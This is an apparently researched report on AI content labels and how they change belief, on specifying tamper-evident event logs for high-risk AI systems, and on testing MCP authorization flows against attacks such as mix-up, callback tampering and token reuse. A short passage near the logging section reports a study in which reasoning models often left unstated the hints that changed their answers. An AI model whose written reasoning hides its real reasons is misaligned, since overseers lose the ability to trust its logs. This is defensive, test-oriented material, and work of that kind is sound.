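Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, has audited five platforms that promised to label AI content: Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool.

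Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, then worked out which marks each platform had missed.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform missed |
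|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from Google |
| YouTube | About half | Content from Meta, and some other content |
| TikTok | About a third | Content from Meta, and much other content |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Content with only C2PA data, and some from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. Each labelled the output of two companies and missed the third.

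### Where the marks get lost

Some marks fail because the generator and the platform use different formats. Meta's tool records AI origin in an ordinary metadata field that IPTC defined and doesn't write C2PA data, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, Instagram seems to read that field but not C2PA data, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Google and OpenAI both write C2PA data but follow different versions of the specification, and Pinterest could interpret only OpenAI's simpler records. IPTC recommends that generators write both the IPTC field and C2PA data.

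Other marks disappear during upload, when a platform re-encodes a file to make smaller copies without copying the metadata. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms tested kept the content credentials on an AI-generated video or let users see them. A platform can still read a credential before discarding it and show its own label, but viewers then have to trust the platform because they can't check the signature.

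A platform may also read a mark without showing users anything. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In the Washington Post test, only YouTube displayed a notice. The notice, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in the video's description, which viewers see only if they click.

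Indicator found that whether a platform labelled content depended on how the content was made, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. The failures were systematic, so a tester could find many of them with a fixed set of files. Testing every combination of three generators, two file types, two upload devices and five platforms would take 60 uploads. If the specification lists the marks a platform must recognise, the tester can score each upload as a pass or fail.

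### What the percentages leave out

The percentage of files an audit finds labelled depends on which files the auditor chose. LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, so its score would have been 50% if half the files had come from Meta. A different mix of files could therefore explain part of the change between October and March. Files from the same generator also tend to be labelled or missed together, so Instagram's 105 images amount to far fewer than 105 independent trials.

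The audits' mix of content also differs from what people see every day. Indicator's March files came from three large companies, but a forger can choose a model that adds no marks. The audits count posts rather than views, so an unlabelled video with ten million views counts the same as one with very few. The published rates cover only AI-made content, so they don't measure how often platforms wrongly label human-made pictures. Both audits took place before the EU and California duties on providers began in August 2026, and the rates may have changed since.

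Someone who sees no label can try a detector, which both laws require providers to offer. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 providers whose estimated traffic was high enough for California's law to apply. The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and specialists in avatars and audio. Indicator and WITNESS found public detectors for only six. After 243 tests, they reported that just one of the six had correctly identified every image from its own company's tool.

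Indicator published these results ten days after the duties began, so some providers may simply have been late. The count of perfect detectors also doesn't distinguish a detector that missed one image from one that missed most of them. Even so, a person with a suspicious picture would often have found no tool to check it and, where one existed, would have needed to know which company's detector to try.

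### What a label does to belief

Most experiments find that a label makes people somewhat less likely to believe an AI-generated picture. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. In the first experiment, with 3,223 participants, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. A fall of 0.14 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.27 to about the 39th.

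In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a larger effect among 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had almost the same effect.

A label that made people doubt everything would also lower belief in false posts, so lower belief alone doesn't show that labels improve people's judgement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by showing 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts each. Half the claims were true, and half of the true claims and half of the false ones came with an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw wrong labelling on a third of the posts. The table compares the group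 that saw no labels with the other two combined.

| Claim and image | Correct judgements when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9% of the time) than when they weren't (82.1%). But their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, on a scale where zero means guessing. That drop was barely statistically significant.

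Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, when it described only the origin of the image. Their posts pairing true claims with AI images were somewhat artificial, because they couldn't find enough real examples and rewrote the captions of false posts. Few news organisations currently illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so this misreading may do little harm for now.

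Users' opinions of labels are a poor substitute for such a test. Among the participants who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. But in the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3% reported noticing unlabeled AI images.

### Trust in what has no label

Labelling some AI images may also lead viewers to assume that unlabelled images are genuine. To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each participant in the label groups six AI images and six real photographs, and labelled three of the AI images. Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the direct effect.

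Most of that increase may be harmless or even useful, because it was clearest for the real photographs. For unlabelled AI images alone, the estimate was smaller and could have been due to chance. Höltervennhoff and colleagues provide stronger evidence about another kind of fake, an ordinary photograph presented with a false claim. People believed these claims more often when some images had AI labels. A forger could therefore benefit from labels by putting a false caption on an old photograph, which should not get an AI label.

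Their mislabelling group also did worse on false claims with AI images than the group with correct labels. This fits the idea that people follow labels, but some of the loss comes from missing warnings, so it doesn't show that people trust an unlabelled fake more than they would in a feed without labels.

The effect on unlabelled pictures matters most when a platform labels only a few AI images. On Pawelczyk and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in a picture by about 0.09, and seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019. If both figures held on a platform that labelled 14% of AI images, as Instagram did in March, the labels would lower average belief in AI images by 0.013 and the missing labels would raise it by 0.016, leaving almost no net change. This estimate is rough because half the AI images in the experiment had labels, and viewers who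 see fewer labels may infer less from a missing one.

Explaining the labelling policy may not solve the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that in earlier research on fact-checking labels, the same effect, called *implied truth*, persisted even after researchers told participants how the labelling worked.

### Persuasion and sharing

A label may make people doubt a text without changing their opinion on its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant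 effect on support for it.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. This increase differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label is therefore unlikely to have made the arguments much less persuasive, even though 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

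This result doesn't necessarily mean that the label failed. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument isn't weaker because a machine wrote it. But the experiment gives little support to legislators who expect labels to protect voters from large amounts of persuasive AI text. The researchers also chose topics that few people had firm views on, so the result may not apply to more divisive issues.

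The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing and engagement is mixed. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* reports that labels on videos lowered perceived authenticity but had no direct effect on trust or sharing intentions. But Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, describes a Copenhagen Business School study in which people engaged less with labelled posts, especially emotional ones. In *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, young TikTok users said they would watch a realistic AI clip for longer when it had a label, perhaps out of curiosity.

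### A deepfake after a warning

A deepfake can influence people who know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a video of someone confessing. In the first two experiments, a local official admitted taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. The table gives the share of participants who believed the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

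| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Video with the confession obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped a great deal, but about half of those who received it still relied on the confession. Among participants who had seen a warning and said they believed the video was fake, 45% to 54% still relied on the confession. In the second experiment, a false warning cut the share who relied on a real confession from 89.7% to 65.8%.

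The groups that saw the deepfake with a specific warning had only 34 to 75 members. The people in the videos were also fictional, and participants had little other information about them, so some may have treated the confession as a clue to the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same partial effect in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but belief stayed higher than among people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, even a warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. This scenario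 was also fictional, but with these larger groups the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

### From a marked file to a noticed label

Most of these experiments made the label hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues, for example, showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video. They caution that real labels are often subtle and may work less well because people overlook them.

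The design of a label affects how many people notice it. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports an experiment in which a text notice during the first three seconds of an advertisement led to a 28% increase in awareness that AI had made it, and a notice kept on screen throughout led to a 36% increase. An icon was the least effective, although 42% of respondents preferred it.

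Surveys are less precise. According to MediaPost, 77% of respondents in the research for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* used news daily, but only 19% saw AI labels daily. The figures can't show whether publishers rarely used AI, left it unlabelled or added labels that readers overlooked.

An example with invented numbers shows how the losses add up. An exposure here means one person seeing one AI-generated item.

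| Step | Share that succeeds | Exposures left out of 100 | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator marks its output | 90% | 90 | A conformance test of the generator |
| The mark leads to a visible label | 50% | 45 | A field audit of platforms |
| The viewer notices the label | 40% | 18 | A study of viewers |

Viewers notice a label in only 18% of exposures. A conformance test of the generator covers only the first step, and perfecting that step would raise that share to 20%. If platforms instead showed a label for 90% of marks, it would rise to 32%.

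The benefit to viewers is even smaller. If a noticed label improves judgements of false claims with AI images by 2.8 percentage points, the difference in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, and 18% of exposures carry a noticed label, the average improvement is 0.5 points, or five more correct judgements per 1,000 exposures. The benefit of a noticed label could be larger if some participants in the experiment overlooked the labels. The calculation also leaves out the harm to judgements of other posts.

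A requirement writer can extend testing to the second step by listing the marks that a platform must recognise and the label it must then display. Testing the third step requires people. A tester could let 300 viewers scroll through a realistic feed, without mentioning labels beforehand, and then ask each viewer whether one particular post had a label. Asking some viewers about posts without labels would show how many were guessing.

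## Specifying and testing event logs

An AI system that screens job applications can reject someone without anyone seeing the decision. If the applicant complains three months later, the employer needs a record of what the system received, did and returned. An event log supplies this record if it covers the rejection, nobody has altered it and the employer still has it. Pass-or-fail tests work well for checking whether a log has been altered or kept, but it is harder to show that a log covers everything that happened.

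### Who must record and who must keep

The logs that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. It applies from a later date to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

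The article lists log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must show four items that a tester can check directly: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If the screening system runs on its maker's servers, the employer may control no logs, and neither article requires the maker to hand over a copy. The employer should secure access to the logs in the contract.

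### Two standards that should supply the detail

Two standards cover AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft European prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international committee writes the technical specification, and CEN and CENELEC fit it into European law. Their draft, *prEN 18229-1*, therefore makes ISO/IEC 24970 part of its requirements and adds an annex that relates its clauses to the AI Act.

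In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. The project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* standard now gives the international text a 2026 edition number, but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN-CENELEC's page gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version. A first edition could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

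A maker that follows a European standard gains a presumption of conformity with the law only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission did this in October 2026 for a standard on quality management, Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A draft such as prEN 18229-1 can't yet give a maker that presumption.

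ISO standards use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. In CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a log entry "can" include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity rating. Entries "should" have timestamps. A fuller information model, with a sample data structure, is in an annex that is only informative. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrotechnical association, reports that a later clause does require some information, including error codes, retries, recovery steps and component identifiers, but that the standard imposes no fixed schema.

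The draft is stricter about documentation. The maker "shall" justify its choice of events, explain how accurate its timestamps are, specify its data structures and state what happens when the log runs out of memory. Testers can then check the log against the maker's own documents and give a pass or fail verdict, but a maker that documents a log with little information and produces exactly that log will pass. Buyers who want to compare products need to put their own list of fields in the contract.

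OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, already publishes standard field names for recording calls to AI models and agents' tool calls. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, passes an identifier along with each request so that engineers can match entries in different services' logs. Both were designed mainly for finding faults, and neither stops an insider from editing a record. The IETF's SCITT project addresses that problem with signed statements in an append-only log. The log's operator issues a receipt for each entry.

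### Choosing what goes into the log

Makers should start from the risks when choosing which events to log. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) advises them to go through the measures they take against each risk and decide which ones need evidence. For the job-screening system, the events might include each application received, each score, each tool call, each human override and each change of model. According to the ISO draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft has a clause on reassessing the list. A test report should therefore state which version of the event list the tester used.

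The fields must record the information an investigator will need. CEN-CENELEC defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. Investigators can't verify the first of these from a log that omits the model version. AESIA's list of common fields includes the version, the configuration, the source of the input and links to related records.

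When a log covers more than one machine, differences between their clocks can make events appear out of order. If the agent's clock is two seconds fast, the applicant database may appear to have carried out a request before the agent sent it. Local time also repeats an hour each autumn in places where the clocks go back. The requirement should specify universal time, a maximum clock error and a sequence number for each record. A request identifier stored by both machines lets an investigator match the entries even when the clocks differ.

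Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. For example, a rejected applicant might suspect discrimination only after the employer publishes its annual hiring figures. The European draft requires that if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the maker must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute it.

An event log needs rules for who can read, write and delete it. According to VDE, the ISO draft leaves these rules to a governance scheme, and allows third parties access only if they have permission and can store the logs securely and delete them later. The agent's operator should not be able to edit the log. The law may also decide who owns the data. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of a car's crash data to the car's owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order to read it.

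Detailed logs hold a lot of personal data. AESIA's example for an insulin system records the patient's blood glucose before and after every dose, and its example for staff promotions records each candidate's education and experience. An investigator might need all of this data, but it could also be stolen. The job-screening log can instead store an application's reference number and a hash of the version the system read. The hash will reveal any later edit, but the employer must keep the original version somewhere to know what the system read.

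### One tool call, written out

The table shows an invented record that the screening agent might write when it rejects an application.

| Field | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 2 | Its place in the log |
| Time | 2028-03-14T09:26:53.120Z | When the agent made the call, in universal time |
| System | screening-agent 4.2, settings file 17 | Which version acted |
| Task | task-5580 | Which request from a person led to the call |
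| User | recruiter-209 | Who made that request |
| Authority | Token ID 88f1, scope "change application status" | What permission the agent used |
| Tool | Applicant database, "set status" | Which service the agent called |
| Input | Application 7731, new status "rejected" | What the agent asked for |
| Application file | Hash of the version read | What the agent had in front of it |
| Result | Accepted, request ID c-4471 | What the database replied |
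| Human review | None | Whether anyone checked the decision |
| Previous hash | Hash of record 1 | That the record follows record 1 |

The record contains an identifier for the access token rather than the token itself, because anyone who read the token in the log might be able to use it. The record doesn't give a reason for the rejection. The agent could add its score and the criteria it applied, which would help the employer answer the complaint.

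### Tests the log can pass

A tester who has this list of fields can write tests with clear verdicts:

| Test | What the tester does | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Exports the log and runs a program that checks its format | Every record has the documented structure |
| Required fields | Triggers one event of each kind, including a refused tool call | Every field is present and matches what happened |
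| Time order | Sets the clock back an hour while the agent works | The sequence numbers still give the true order |
| Retention | Moves the clock forward on a test copy | Records last for the required period and disappear after the stated limit |
| Hold | Freezes one record, then moves the clock past the limit | The frozen record is still there |
| Full storage | Fills the log's disk | The system reacts as its documentation specifies |
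| Alteration | Changes one record, deletes another and swaps two more | The checking program reports all three |

The refused call matters because a careless programmer might write code that logs "accepted" as soon as the agent sends a request. The refused call's record would then satisfy the schema but be false.

For the test with a full disk, the maker has to choose whether the system stops or keeps running when it can't log events. The job-screening agent can stop until someone frees some space, since a delayed decision does little harm. An insulin system that stopped for the same reason could injure the patient, so its maker might let it continue and record the gap in the log.

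### A chain of four records

A log can reveal alterations if each record includes a hash of the one before. Real systems use hashes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Each record has a code number, and its hash is the last two digits of the sum of its code number and three times the previous hash.

| Record | Event | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
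| 1 | Agent opens application 7731 | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent rejects application 7731 | 45 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 81 |
| 3 | Agent opens application 7732 | 27 | 3 × 81 + 27 = 270 | 70 |
| 4 | Agent shortlists application 7732 | 51 | 3 × 70 + 51 = 261 | 61 |

Suppose an employee deletes record 2 to hide the rejection. The checking program now goes from record 1 to record 3 and calculates 3 × 12 + 27 = 63. The stored hash is 70, so the program reports a break.

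An employee who understands the method can also recalculate every hash after the deletion. Record 3 gets the hash 63, and record 4 gets 40, the last two digits of 3 × 63 + 51 = 240. The checking program then finds nothing wrong unless someone has kept the original final hash, 61, where the employee cannot change it. The company can send the latest hash to an outside party every hour, or have a time-stamping authority sign it. The outside copy also reveals when someone has cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Records written since the last copy remain unprotected.

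A program has to read an entire hash chain to check it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, arranges its hashes in a tree instead. An auditor with a trusted copy of the top hash can confirm that a log of a million records contains a particular one by checking about 20 hashes.

A chain can conflict with privacy law, because deleting an applicant's personal data from a record would break the chain. The maker can avoid this by storing the personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. A plain hash of a name is weak protection, since anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match. The program should add a long random number to the name before hashing it, and delete the number when it deletes the name.

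### Events that nobody wrote down

Suppose the agent also rejected application 7733 but never wrote a record of it. The hashes are still 12, 81, 70 and 61, and they match any outside copy. The chain covers only the records in the log, so checking it can't reveal an event that was never recorded.

Finding the missing event requires a second source. The applicant database keeps its own log, which records that the agent rejected 7731, shortlisted 7732 and rejected 7733. Comparing request identifiers in the two logs reveals the missing entry. If the agent's log instead contains a call that the database never received, either the request was lost or the record is false.

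A tester can measure this by having the agent make 300 varied tool calls, including some that time out and some during which the agent crashes. If the tester chooses the calls independently and all 300 appear in both logs, the 3/*n* formula supports the claim that fewer than 1% of similar calls would be missing a record. Makers can reduce missing records by routing every call through a separate program that records the request before forwarding it, then adds the result. After a crash, the log will contain a request with no result, so an investigator will at least know where to look. Calls that bypass the program will still leave no record.

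The second source should also be under someone else's control. If one administrator can edit both logs, agreement between them proves little. Some harmful events also leave no record at any other service. If an agent never opens a job application, it makes no tool call, so neither log has an entry. CEN-CENELEC's definition of an event covers this case because it includes an expected change that does not occur. The employer can compare the list of applications received with the list of decisions and investigate any application that has no decision.

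### What recorders in aircraft and cars have taught investigators

An early proposal for the AI logging standard, published by BSI, Britain's standards body, records support for a "blackbox" approach, in which a system stores data for retrieval when needed instead of transmitting it live. Aviation has used this method for decades. US rules require flight data recorders on newer airliners to store 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours of data.

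The tests above include a hold because an AI log with a fixed retention period can lose evidence, as a cockpit voice recorder did in January 2024. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time. Like many recorders at the time, it kept only two hours of audio, so it recorded over the conversation investigators wanted. Later that year, the US Congress required 25-hour recorders.

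Rules for cars show how specific a recorder requirement can be. US regulations on event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash, require the data to survive specified crash tests and remain readable ten days later. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lists the events that a car must record, including the system being switched on or off, a request for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. The car must be able to store at least 2,500 timestamped entries, which the regulation equates to six months of use. A tester can trigger each event and check for the entry. The record helps to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it wasn't designed to explain why the system steered as it did.

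Investigators can answer that question with more detailed logs. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict her path. These data could not show whether the safety driver was watching the road. To determine that, investigators used footage from a camera facing the driver and records from a video streaming service.

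*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when one side of a dispute controls the log. The case concerned a 2019 Florida crash in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a pedestrian. The Washington Post reported that Tesla said it did not have key crash data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered them from the car's computer. The car had sent the data to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash and then deleted its own copy. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. If cars also sent a hash of each crash file to an independent body, a court would know that the file existed, although it would still have to make the company produce it.

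### Reading the log in time

A log prevents harm only if someone reads it and acts. Suppose a faulty update makes the screening agent reject 200 qualified applicants a day. An employer that reviews the log once a week could discover the fault after 1,400 rejections, while an automatic alert on the rejection rate might catch it within hours. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to suspend them if they have reason to think normal use may present a risk, but it does not specify how often they must check. The ISO draft calls for the maker to recommend a frequency, and a contract can turn that recommendation into a deadline. A tester can then create a burst of false rejections on a test copy and measure how long the alert takes.

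Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. A log of this text can establish only that the model wrote it, so an investigator can't assume that it gives the real reason for a decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse.

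The employer can also investigate the cause by running the same application through the system again with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name or age. If the decisions differ consistently over many runs, that detail probably affects the outcome. The employer can do this only if it has kept the original input, the model version and the settings, and if the maker still has that version available to run.

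## Testing authorization flows in agent protocols

The job-screening agent's log recorded the identifier of the access token behind each rejection. That identifier helps establish who was responsible only if the token was issued to the right program with the right person's consent. The authorization flow is meant to ensure this, and a tester can check much of it by sending invalid messages and seeing whether the programs refuse them.

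### One calendar request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find a free hour next week. An online service holds the user's calendar, and a remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gives assistants access to it. The steps below follow the July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules.

The assistant's client first requests the calendar without a token and gets a 401 refusal. The refusal points the client to the authorization server and should also list the scope it needs, such as permission to read events. This step keeps out strangers who have found the server's address.

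The client then needs an identifier at the authorization server, so that the server can identify the program making the request and send the user's browser to the right place after login, known as the callback address. In MCP's preferred method, the identifier is the web address of a document in which the client's maker lists the client's name and permitted callback addresses. The authorization server fetches this document and checks the callback address against it. To have the result sent to another website, an impostor would first have to take over the maker's website. In an older method, dynamic client registration, the client submits its own details and gets an identifier at once. An attacker can register the same way, using a well-known assistant's name and the attacker's own callback address.

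The client now opens a consent page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves access. The page protects the user only if it shows which program is requesting access and where the result will be sent. Desktop assistants usually receive the result at "localhost", an address on the user's computer, and a malicious program on the same computer can listen there too.

After the user approves, the browser carries a one-time code to the callback address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) prevents an attacker who intercepts the code from exchanging it first. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random secret and sends the authorization server only its hash. To redeem the code, the client must present the secret, which the server hashes and compares with the hash it received earlier. An attacker who has seen both the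 code and the hash still can't work out the secret.

In a "mix-up" attack, a dishonest authorization server tries to trick a client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), this attack is more common where a single client connects to many servers. The client must therefore record the name of the authorization server it expects a reply from and compare it, character by character, with any name in the reply. A name with an extra slash at the end must fail. If the authorization server has announced that it always includes its name, the client must also reject a reply without one. If the server has made no such announcement and the reply contains no name, the client proceeds without protection against this attack.

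The token works at only one MCP server. Suppose the user has also connected the assistant to a recipe server run by a criminal, who receives a token for recipes and tries it on the calendar's MCP server. That server must refuse it. If the user later asks the assistant to add a meeting, the read-only token isn't enough, so the calendar's server refuses the request with code 403 and lists the extra scope needed. The MCP specification requires this code (MUST) in its general list of errors but only recommends it (SHOULD) in its description of this case, so a tester would have to ask the maintainers which applies.

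The last step is a second authorization flow. MCP forbids the MCP server to pass on the assistant's token, so the server needs its own permission from the calendar service. While the user logs in to the calendar service, the MCP server has to keep track of which client to return to. Some servers put the client's callback address in the login page's URL without protecting it. An attacker can change the callback address, send the altered link to the user and receive the authorization code.

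| Step | What a tester tries | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A request without a token | Code 401 and a pointer to the authorization server |
| Registration | A known assistant's name with a callback on an unrelated website | The authorization server rejects the callback |
| Consent | A login with a localhost callback | The page shows the address and a warning |
| One-time code | Redeeming it without the secret, then redeeming one code twice | No token without the secret, and only one token per code |
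| Issuer check | A reply that names a different authorization server | The client discards the code |
| Token | A valid token for the recipe server | Code 401 |
| Second hop | A changed return address during the calendar login | The MCP server stops the login |

### Rules that changed four times in twenty months

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules up to November 2025. The last row of the table comes from the July 2026 revision.

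| Revision | What it said about authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing mandatory for remote servers |
| March 2025 | Use OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Point clients to the authorization server; accept only tokens issued for this server |
| November 2025 | Prefer published client documents; keep dynamic registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Check the issuer's name; never reuse a client's credentials at another authorization server; dynamic registration deprecated |

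A contract that requires conformance to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has to name a revision, because the authorization rules change between revisions. A developer who followed MCP's March 2025 recommendation to offer dynamic registration now runs a feature that the project discourages. Servers may still offer it, and MCP's policy leaves at least a year between deprecating a feature and removing it. An unchanged client that conformed in November 2025 could fail the July 2026 rules because it lacks the issuer check. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027 and plans two revisions a year after that.

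Authorization is still optional in the July text. A remote server that supports it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, so one that uses another method, such as a fixed password for each customer, departs only from a recommendation. A server can let anyone use its tools without checking their identity and still truthfully claim to conform to MCP 2026-07-28.

A buyer can close this gap by making the option compulsory: "the server refuses every tool request that lacks a valid token, and follows the authorization rules of 28 July 2026". The maker's evidence should then cover those rules. *Conformance evidence* is a good example of a limited claim. The project connected official client libraries to its server, but its test program supplied the token. *Conformance evidence* therefore states that these tests don't show whether the libraries can find an authorization server or obtain a token themselves.

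### A survey of 7,973 live servers

Zhou and colleagues measured how developers use these rules. They searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. A script then tried to open an MCP connection to each one, and 7,973 answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

| Access control | Servers | Share |
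|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The share of open servers is therefore a poor estimate of the share of exposed data. The survey also misses servers behind firewalls and on private networks, which the two indexes don't include.

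The researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They arrived at these 119 by elimination:

| Filter | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Uses OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertises dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Not a duplicate | 731 |
| Requires authentication | 699 |
| Allows a complete test | 126 |
| Asks the user to take part in the login | 119 |

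The 119 servers are not a random sample of OAuth servers. The researchers needed dynamic registration to automate their tests, so every server offered the feature behind the most common flaw. They also had to drop 316 servers that they couldn't access because of strict company controls, and those may well be better protected than the rest. Another 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 returned an error during registration.

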